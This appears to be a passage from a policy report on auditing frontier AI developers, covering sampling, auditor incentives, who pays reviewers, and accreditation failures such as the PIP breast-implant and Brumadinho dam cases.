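This arithmetic doesn't work if the company chooses the sample, however large the sample is. A developer that broke its rules in a fifth of its decisions could still hand over 60 files with no violations. If the auditor had drawn the 60 at random, the odds would have been better than 600,000 to one in favour of finding at least one violation. This can happen without dishonesty, because a helpful manager asked for examples will naturally pick files that are complete and well written.

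An auditor who samples at random from the company's own register may still miss violations. An engineer who changes a safeguard without asking the safety unit leaves no entry in the unit's register, so the sample cannot include that change. It is better to sample from a record that the company keeps for another purpose, such as the log of changes to the live service, and ask to see the approval for each sampled change.

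The *Assessment Checklist* calls for "appropriate sampling", but the clause doesn't specify a sample size or method. It requires the auditors to warn the company, in the closing meeting and again in the report, that they saw only a sample. A customer usually sees the certificate but not the report that contains this warning.

### Visits and interviews

The company normally agrees the audit dates with the auditors in advance, and it learns their names early enough to object to any of them. Each auditor normally has a guide from the company, who arranges interviews and may also witness the audit on the company's behalf. These arrangements are practical, because the right people have to be at work and the records have to be at hand, but they also give the company time to tidy up before the audit.

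Certifiers may carry out audits at short notice or without warning to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up a suspension. TÜV NORD CERT, a German certifier, provides for such audits in its service terms. After a scandal over faulty breast implants, European rules for medical devices made unannounced visits routine.

Unannounced visits are most useful for finding problems that a company could fix within hours, such as staff using a model without permission or a monitoring alert that staff routinely ignore. They matter less for checking last year's server logs, which should look the same whether or not the auditor gave notice. During a scheduled visit to an AI developer, an auditor can get much of the same benefit by choosing a database search on the spot and watching an employee run it, so that the company has no time to edit the results.

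Interviews can reveal how the documents came about, and may also bring up habits, such as cutting corners, that don't appear in any record. The minutes may record that a committee considered a safety report and approved a release, while someone who attended remembers that the report arrived ten minutes before the meeting and that the sales team had already promised customers a date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to know who produced each document and with what incentives. They also want interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff, so that auditors can compare how people make decisions with the written policy.

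Staff may not speak freely, particularly if a company guide sits beside them, and managers can coach them beforehand. The auditor should choose whom to interview, see them alone where possible and check what they say against the records. Frightened employees seldom accuse a manager directly, but they may well tell the auditor which file to ask for.

### Examiners who stay

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest American banks, has long kept examiners in those banks' offices instead of relying on periodic visits. These examiners can read management reports as they appear, question the people who wrote them, and see whether the bank keeps its promises between formal examinations. A bank also finds it harder to mislead someone who is there every day. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reported that Joseph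 Otting, when he headed the OCC, dropped a plan to move the examiners out because he thought it impractical.

That plan was meant to prevent regulatory capture, in which regulators act in the interest of the industry rather than the public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this danger at the OCC in *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). One cause is the hope of a job at the bank. Another is familiarity, since examiners who work among bankers for years may come to share the bankers' view of what counts as a problem and may hesitate to write damaging reports about people they like. GAO notes that some academic researchers consider capture a possible factor in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

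The OCC's main answer is to move the lead examiner at each large bank to a different bank every five years, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019). The new examiner has no friendships to protect or earlier leniency to defend. The outgoing examiner knows that a successor will soon examine the same bank, and so has a reason not to leave problems unaddressed. But the new examiner has to learn how an enormous bank works and will depend for some time on the bank's own explanations. Rotation also does little about examiners' hopes of a job in the industry, and five years is long enough to form close ties.

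The OCC therefore has other safeguards. Different staff review the findings before the OCC gives the bank its conclusions, and examiners with conflicts of interest must stand aside. In 2019, however, GAO found that the OCC did not require examiners to record key discussions with bankers, even though these could influence whether the OCC took action. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* reported that the OCC also required examination teams to delete drafts of important documents. A colleague reviewing the final version would have had trouble telling whether the examiner had softened it after talking to the bank.

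The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, has also had difficulty with rotation. It told GAO that rotating its lead examiners was one of its 11 defences against capture. GAO has still pressed it to adopt rotation requirements, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

An embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, would be in a similar position to a resident bank examiner. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators. The OCC's five-year limit on postings would be too long here, since five years covers most of Anthropic's history. Shorter postings would be safer, but Brundage and colleagues point out that few people have the necessary technical expertise, and many of them hold shares in the companies. There may not be enough suitable people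 to rotate.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which use all of these methods to different degrees. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of a system, switch some safety filters off, read a few internal documents and interview key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
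| AAL-2, moderate | Months. The auditor also gets partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, incidents and decisions, and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. The auditor has full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
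| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the experts who designed the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such a review can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but it cannot establish whether staff follow the company's documents. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results, and checks that customers are using the same model that the auditor examined. A company could still hide an entire training run at this level, but an AAL-3 auditor would probably discover a large one from records of computing use. AAL-4 borrows from the verification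 of arms-control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already feasible and expected AAL-2 to become so by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought enough investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they marked both dates as uncertain and their cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Both of these levels assume that the company is not trying to deceive the auditor.

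That assumption may be reasonable for many companies, but it limits what an audit can do about the companies that worry people most. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would help with open refusals, but not when the auditor doesn't suspect that a record exists.

An auditor can also assess everything they examine correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditor may test the main public model thoroughly while staff use a more dangerous internal version with wider permissions. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe when the company connects them into an agent that carries out long tasks. Or the company may protect its public service well but the files containing the model badly, so a thief could run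 the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

### Why findings expire

Findings about AI systems also go out of date. The company may keep the same model but rewrite the instructions that accompany each request, loosen a filter, or give the model a tool for searching the web or running programs. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. If the auditor tested the model before it had the new tool, the result may reveal very little about the system customers use now.

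The sampling formula also shows roughly how fast this can happen. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance each week of a change big enough to overturn a finding. The chance that the finding still holds after 13 weeks is 0.95^13, or about 51 per cent. After a year, when the surveillance auditors return, it is about 7 per cent.

Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the live system's behaviour automatically. They also propose "live certification", in which each certificate would state the conditions it depended on, such as the model's version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until it had reviewed the change.

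Aviation has a similar rule, which requires an organisation to seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers change their products much more often, and it is hard to say which changes should trigger a review. If every adjustment to a filter did, the certificate would rarely be in force, and a company might postpone a useful safety fix to avoid losing it. If only large changes did, a long series of small ones could produce a very different system under the same certificate. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but there is no agreed equivalent for changes to an AI system.

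## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A reviewer may write a more favourable report than the evidence supports because it hopes the developer will hire it again, even if it has enough auditor days, a random sample and full access. This is the weakness of auditee-pays, in which the organisation under review chooses and pays its reviewer. Auditee-pays is the usual arrangement in financial auditing and in the certification of management systems.

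### What leniency is worth

A reviewer that reports a serious fault may lose the client. One that overlooks the fault is more likely to keep the client, but someone may find out. If only money mattered, the reviewer would report honestly when:

*p* × *L* > (*b* − *a*) × *F*

Here *F* is the value of the client's future fees. The reviewer's chance of keeping them is *a* after an honest report and *b* after a lenient one. The chance that someone exposes the leniency is *p*, and *L* is what the reviewer loses if that happens.

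Suppose a reviewer's future fees come to $1 million, roughly the price of two or three AAL-1 reviews, and leniency raises the chance of keeping them from 60 to 90 per cent. Leniency is then worth $300,000. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed $6 million for honesty to be more profitable, but with a 20 per cent chance it need only exceed $1.5 million.

A small reviewer may not have $6 million to lose. A fine can't take more than the firm owns, and a ban costs it only the fees it would have earned. A reviewer with five clients, each worth $1 million in future fees, would lose at most $5 million from a ban. At a 5 per cent risk, its expected loss is $250,000, which is less than it gains from leniency towards one client. With ten such clients, the expected loss would be $500,000, and honesty would be more profitable. Since there are few frontier developers, a specialist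 reviewer will probably have few clients and depend heavily on each.

The inequality leaves out the money a reviewer saves by skipping expensive tests once it has decided to pass the client. It also leaves out conscience, which keeps many reviewers honest even when leniency would be more profitable.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that since 1996 has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an outside firm, which visited three times a year to measure the plant's emissions. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant would have cost around 40,000,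 so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of the 473 plants subject to these audits around the state's two largest cities, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

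Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor from a central pool at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. These repeat readings, called back-checks, usually took place within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

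Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings at these plants as within the legal limit. The false reporting was most blatant for soot and dust from boilers. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings for this pollutant were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

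The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not depend on recruiting more honest firms. Many auditors in Gujarat could report accurately once they had a reason to, although some may fit the argument by Max Bazerman and other psychologists that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, however hard they try.

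Plants under the new system also responded by cutting pollution. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate by a third to a half. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones.

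Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to punish what they revealed. A truthful report on a developer's safety programme may likewise achieve little if no customer, insurer or authority acts on it.

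The experiment also could not force plants to submit to an audit. In each year at least a quarter of the plants in both groups filed no report, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the non-filers under the old system included especially dirty plants. Where certification is voluntary, a careless developer can also choose not to be reviewed.

### Which part of the treatment worked

In the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and how often someone checked, all at once and for the same plants. They say they cannot separate the effects of these changes, because 473 plants were too few to test each alone. People often cite the result as proof that the audited company should not pay the auditor, but it does not show what changing only who pays would achieve.

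The evidence on two of the components is weaker. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, when the pollution auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

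The separate effects of random assignment, central payment and the higher fee are still unknown. Duflo and colleagues expect that none would have done much alone, and the inequality suggests why. If an authority assigns the auditor, leniency no longer helps to win the next contract, so *b* − *a* falls to zero. The auditor could still save money by inventing the readings, or take a bribe. Back-checks make both riskier, but a low fee would still not cover the cost of an honest audit. If plants could choose their auditors, an audit firm known for leniency would keep attracting business even when its fee came from a pool.

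Copying the back-checks would be harder in AI. Two competent teams that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second team could repeat a developer's model tests or draw a new sample of release decisions, but whether a safety unit is independent enough is a matter of judgement, and two reviewers could disagree about it without either being lenient. On such questions, paying reviewers for accuracy would reward them for guessing what the back-checkers would say.

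Governments have adopted parts of the design. Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). In August 2025, India issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and to have no financial or consulting ties to the project (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But the rules leave fees and payment to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

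### What predicts how many faults an auditor records

Clothing and electronics brands hire firms to inspect working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. Because the firm had audited every factory at least twice, the study could compare audits of the same factory that were done by different auditors or paid for by different parties.

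Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). They recorded 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had inspected the factory before. That supports rotating individual auditors, although a returning auditor also knows the factory better and could in principle find more violations.

The make-up of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid. Teams recorded 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had completed, or about one more for every seven courses. Recorded violations also rose with auditors' experience, but at a diminishing rate. All-male teams recorded the fewest violations, while all-female teams recorded about 5 per cent more and mixed teams 7 per cent more. Auditors found slightly more violations in unannounced audits than in announced ones, but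 the difference could have been due to chance.

The study was observational, and nobody repeated the inspections to find the true number of violations. If brands had let their better suppliers pay for their own inspections, those inspections would have found fewer violations even if payment had no effect. Short and colleagues found that the brands nearly always decided who paid, and found no sign in interviews that a factory's record influenced the decision.

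An 8 per cent difference is small compared with the 80 per cent fall in false reports in Gujarat. One likely reason the difference is so small is that the factories usually had little say in who inspected them, so even those that paid could not easily choose a lenient firm. If so, who chooses the reviewer matters more than who pays. The industries and methods are too different for the comparison to settle this, but it suggests that an inexpensive first step for AI would be to let the developer pay while someone else chooses the reviewer.

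### What financial auditing changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which kept the system in which companies pay their own auditors but put limits on it.

The act bars auditors from selling their clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping and financial system design. This reduces *F*, the future income that a strict audit puts at risk. Earlier research that Short and colleagues cite found that auditors were more lax when they had other lucrative services to sell to the client. A reviewer that also hoped to sell an AI developer security advice would have the same incentive to be lax.

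The partner in charge of the audit must hand over to another after five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, supported rotating firms as well, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Rotating partners limits personal friendships, though the firm still has just as much income at stake. Rotating firms would not necessarily solve the problem either. Gujarat's three-year limit was in force throughout the years when its auditors were inventing readings, and a firm that must leave one plant still wants other plants to hear that it is accommodating.

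Sarbanes-Oxley also moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors, which sets the auditor's pay and oversees its work. These directors have more reason than the finance chief to want bad news early, so a strict auditor should be less likely to lose the account. An AI developer could likewise have independent directors hire the reviewer of its safety programme. This would be easy, and better than leaving the choice to the executive in charge of releases. However, the directors would still work for the company's shareholders, and much of the harm from AI would fall on people who own no shares.

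Credit-rating agencies made a smaller change. In 2008 they agreed with New York's attorney general to charge clients upfront for ratings. A client could no longer withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating, but it could still take its next deal to another agency.

In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Brundage and colleagues borrow several of the milder measures for AI. They propose standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and AI companies.

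### Whether reputation is enough

Defenders of having the audited company pay its reviewer reply that reviewers need a good reputation to get work. They argue that a certificate from a firm known for leniency is worthless to the company that buys it, so a sensible reviewer will turn down money for a dishonest review.

Evidence from Gujarat gives some support for this. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Pande and her co-authors, who also ran the experiment, found that some auditors did good work even though the plants chose and paid them. These auditors seemed to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The economists suggest that good auditors stay in business by lending their reputations to selected plants, which the regulator then leaves alone. They also note that an audit firm can build a reputation with good work, then cut costs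 while still benefiting from that reputation. Even with a few good auditors in the market, nearly a third of readings were false.

The kind of reputation that helps a reviewer also depends on who hires it. If clients want an easy pass, a reputation for leniency brings in business. In Gujarat, the plants chose their own auditors, and lenient firms did well. If an insurer or a worried customer picked the reviewer, a reputation for strictness would be worth more.

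The number of competitors may also matter. Duflo and colleagues think reviewers have more reason to protect their reputations in markets with few firms, but add that recent American history shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight. Before 2008, the large rating agencies were well known and had few rivals. Strobl and Xia, in a study Duflo and colleagues cite, compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed most where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

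Andersen also had a reputation to protect, and losing it destroyed the firm. Before the collapse, though, the chance of exposure must have seemed small, and the partners who dealt with Enron earned the fees while the whole firm bore the risk. Exposure is likely to be even slower in AI safety, because a lenient review may go unnoticed until there is a serious accident.

### Other people who could pay

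Brundage and colleagues think alternatives to having the auditee pay deserve urgent study. They list several but do not estimate their costs or recommend one, because there is little evidence on how any of them would work. The table compares the main options.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All developers pay a levy into a common fund | No single developer's fee depends on its result | Someone must collect and spend the money, and careful developers subsidise the review of careless ones |
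| A regulator assigns the reviewer | Leniency does not win the next contract | The regulator needs expert staff, and a poor match wastes months |
| Insurers pay | An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk | The insurer cares about the losses it covers, and premiums rise to pay for the review |
| Large customers pay | They want to know about faults before they buy | Each customer would rather let another pay, and none represents the public |
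| Philanthropists pay | The reviewer needs no fee from the developer | Money is limited and may stop, and donors have interests of their own |

A review costs about the same whoever pays for it. Suppose ten developers each have one AAL-2 review a year at $1 million, and a second team repeats one review in five at full price. The total is $12 million a year before administrative costs. If the ten companies together had revenue of $50 billion, a levy of 0.024 per cent would cover it. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect that even a small levy could pay for many more audits.

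Raising the money is therefore a minor problem compared with deciding who controls it. If an industry body ran the fund, developers could together favour lenient reviewers as easily as a single developer could. The Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

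Assignment by lot would also need changes for AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, and their organisations specialise. Apollo Research mostly tests models for deception and SecureBio assesses biological risks, so a random draw could send deception experts to judge a developer's defences against bioweapons. A regulator could instead draw from a list of qualified teams in each field, which would still give the developer no say in who came next. Like the bank supervisors, the regulator would have to weigh experience against familiarity when deciding how long each team should stay.

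Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for auditors, because an insurer that misjudges a risk pays for its mistake. This incentive works best for losses within the policy's limit. If a developer had $500 million of cover and its model caused $200 billion of damage, the insurer would bear 0.25 per cent of the loss. The insurer would have good reason to pay for a review of common, moderate failures, but much less reason to investigate the rare catastrophes that most worry critics of frontier AI. A government could require much more cover, but insurers might then refuse to sell it.

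Outside assessors of frontier AI are currently funded partly by donations and partly by payments from AI companies. A reviewer funded by donations does not depend on the developer's fee, but the developer still has influence because the reviewer needs access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to the loss of that access. For a non-profit whose donors and staff expect it to work on the newest systems, losing access could be as damaging as losing its largest client. A developer could ease this pressure by signing a contract that guarantees the reviewer access to its next several models, whatever the reviewer says about the current one.

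## Who checks the certifiers

A reviewer with secure fees and guaranteed access can still do careless work, and a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell. Most industries that rely on certificates therefore have accreditation bodies, which examine the certifiers. These bodies mainly check that a certifier follows its procedures, which is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, audited a French maker of breast implants for more than twelve years without noticing that the company was filling them with the wrong silicone.

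### How a certifier gets accredited

A certifier applies to an accreditation body, usually the national one, and names the standards it wants to be recognised for. Each EU country has a single accreditation body, which is not allowed to make a profit. Several accreditation bodies compete in the United States.

The accreditation body's assessors first compare the certifier's rules with ISO/IEC 17021-1. The standard prescribes how to run an audit and requires the certifier to identify threats to its impartiality, set competence criteria for its auditors, hold insurance or reserves against liability, and handle complaints and appeals. The assessors then visit the certifier's office and read a selection of client files. They check whether the auditors had the right qualifications and enough days for the audit, and whether someone other than the auditors made the final decision.

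Accreditation bodies also accompany the certifier's auditors to some clients and watch them work, which is called a witnessed audit. This is usually their most direct check on the facts behind a certificate, but it is still quite indirect. The auditors know they are being watched, so they are likely to take more care than usual. The witness is there to judge the auditors and sees only what the client shows them, so both will miss any evidence the client removed before the visit.

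Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and those that pass join an arrangement to accept each other's accreditations. *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The International Accreditation Forum ran the arrangement for certifiers, and a sister organisation ran the one for laboratories, until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both on 1 January 2026. According to ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, the two organisations decided in October 2019 to merge, and the new one admitted 156 accreditation bodies in 2025.

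This system has some of the weaknesses it is meant to correct. Certifiers pay fees to the bodies that accredit them, and where several accreditation bodies compete, a certifier can choose among them. The accreditation bodies also have some reason to be lenient when they evaluate each other, since each will later be evaluated itself. Accreditation is often voluntary, so a firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it, and many customers would not know to ask whether the firm is accredited.

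### The standard for AI certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. Accreditation bodies can use these requirements as criteria for accrediting certifiers, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). BSI, the British standards body, links the need for specific competence criteria to how new this certification market is in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

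The contents list published by ISO (2025) separates generic from specific technical competence. It also has a clause on how personnel demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and covers outside auditors and technical experts. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas in which AI is unusually hard to audit.

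The competence requirements take up about four pages, and the rules and worked examples for calculating audit time about fourteen. Page counts are a crude measure, but the imbalance makes sense because an accreditation body can check the number of audit days far more easily than an auditor's judgement.

The standard also inherits the limits of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a test for knowledge of biological weapons, so an accredited certifier may have no staff who can judge such a test.

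### The breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in the south of France. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a notified body, a certifier that a government has authorised to assess medical devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. TÜV Rheinland also examined the design of the silicone implants, which specified a gel from the American supplier Nusil.

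From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with an unapproved gel of its own to save money. France's Cour de cassation, in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), describes how staff deleted purchases of the unapproved ingredients from the computer records and hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that TÜV Rheinland inspected the premises thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. In March 2010 the French medicines agency, alerted by an abnormal number of ruptures, inspected the factory for two days and discovered the fraud.

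By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants, and there were an estimated 400,000 victims. More than half of the 30,000 women in France who received the implants later had them removed. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was never responsible for checking the implants. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the company's role as verifying the manufacturer's procedures. This position has considerable legal support. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But the court added that a notified body must take all the steps necessary if there are signs that a device may not comply.

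The argument in France was therefore about whether TÜV Rheinland had seen such a sign. PIP had hidden its purchases of the bad gel but had not invented any of the good gel, Nusil, so its records showed that it bought no Nusil at all in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants, roughly as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had inspected the purchasing department that November. Some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was among the first steps of a surveillance audit.

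TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was harder than it looked, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many materials, count only the implants that used it, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. This is a fair point about a year of slightly low purchases, but much less convincing for a year with none, particularly since purchases had been falling sharply since 2002. The appeal judges observed that simply asking Nusil would have settled the matter. TÜV Rheinland also argued that from 2002 to 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' did.

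French courts took a decade to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable over PIP's breast implants. A commercial court held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 because the certifier said it had checked PIP's raw-material records and so should have investigated further, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). In February 2021 the court in Aix, ruling on another group of claims, found TÜV Rheinland liable and, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), ordered it to pay each plaintiff €3,000.

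In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. But it set aside the compensation order, because the Aix judges had held the certifier liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began and well before the 2004 audit that should have exposed it. An appeal court in Lyon had to reconsider the damages. TÜV Rheinland points out that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. That is compatible with the civil finding, since a company can deceive an auditor who had the means to discover the deception.

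The EU has since tightened its rules. A 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices or materials from production. National authorities assess notified bodies jointly with experts from the European Commission and other countries. The authorities must also review a selection of the notified bodies' assessments of manufacturers' technical files. This goes further than ordinary accreditation, because an official who reads the same file may disagree with the certifier's conclusion. However, the official may also be misled if the file is false.

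### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam collapsed at the mining company Vale's iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The dam held tailings, the wet waste left after processing ore, and its collapse killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable.

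Mine operators had to submit such a declaration to the national mining agency twice a year and could not operate a dam without one, so Vale had a great deal to lose if TÜV SÜD refused. iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Minas Gerais obtained internal emails from May 2018 suggesting that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. The prosecutors also say that other certifiers had already identified risks there. The victims' lawyers cite messages from the same month in which employees warned that TÜV SÜD could lose contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam, according to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role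 in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports that the engineers adopted a faulty new calculation method that allowed them to declare the dam safe.

TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when its engineers signed the declarations, that the declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, and that a government inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. It also says that the parent company had no part in issuing the declarations, and that nobody has conclusively established that they caused the collapse.

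No court had decided between these accounts by December 2026. About 1,500 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for more than €600 million under Brazilian law. The court heard from a legal expert in May and began questioning engineers on 2 December. One Brazilian engineer testified that he had not discussed technical questions with his German colleague, according to dpa's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. The claimants' lawyer says Brazilian staff showed the German engineer a presentation on the dam's stability before the decision to certify it. Peters reports in *Die 600-Millionen-Euro-Klage gegen den TÜV* that two Brazilian engineers contradict the claimants on a central point. A ruling is unlikely before 2027.

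The criminal cases are no further along. Hearings in Brazil began in February 2026 and should continue until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years*). In April a higher court reinstated the charges against Vale's former chief executive, bringing the number of accused to 16 (*Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO*). Four of the accused are TÜV SÜD employees. Prosecutors in Munich received a criminal complaint in October 2019 and had not brought charges by December 2026. Folhapress' *'Tüv Süd tenta abrasileirar Justiça alemã', diz irmão de vítima de Brumadinho* (2026) reports concern in the German press that the time limit for prosecution may run out, though the prosecutors say they will finish before it does.

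### A correct file and a wrong conclusion

The PIP auditors had access to the two figures that would have exposed the fraud but did not compare them. At Brumadinho, by contrast, if the prosecutors are right, engineers understood the danger and certified the dam anyway.

Accreditation would have struggled to catch either failure. An assessor who opened the PIP file in 2005 would probably have found audits on schedule, qualified auditors and a record that they had visited the purchasing department. To discover that the conclusion was wrong, the assessor would have had to go back to PIP's own records and do the comparison. A dam declaration is an engineer's opinion about a structure, not a management-system certificate, but an assessor who checked only signatures and qualifications would have learned just as little from it. In Costa's article, the journalist Cristina Serra criticises Brazil's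 public authorities for the same habit of relying on documents that companies submit, without going to the site to check.

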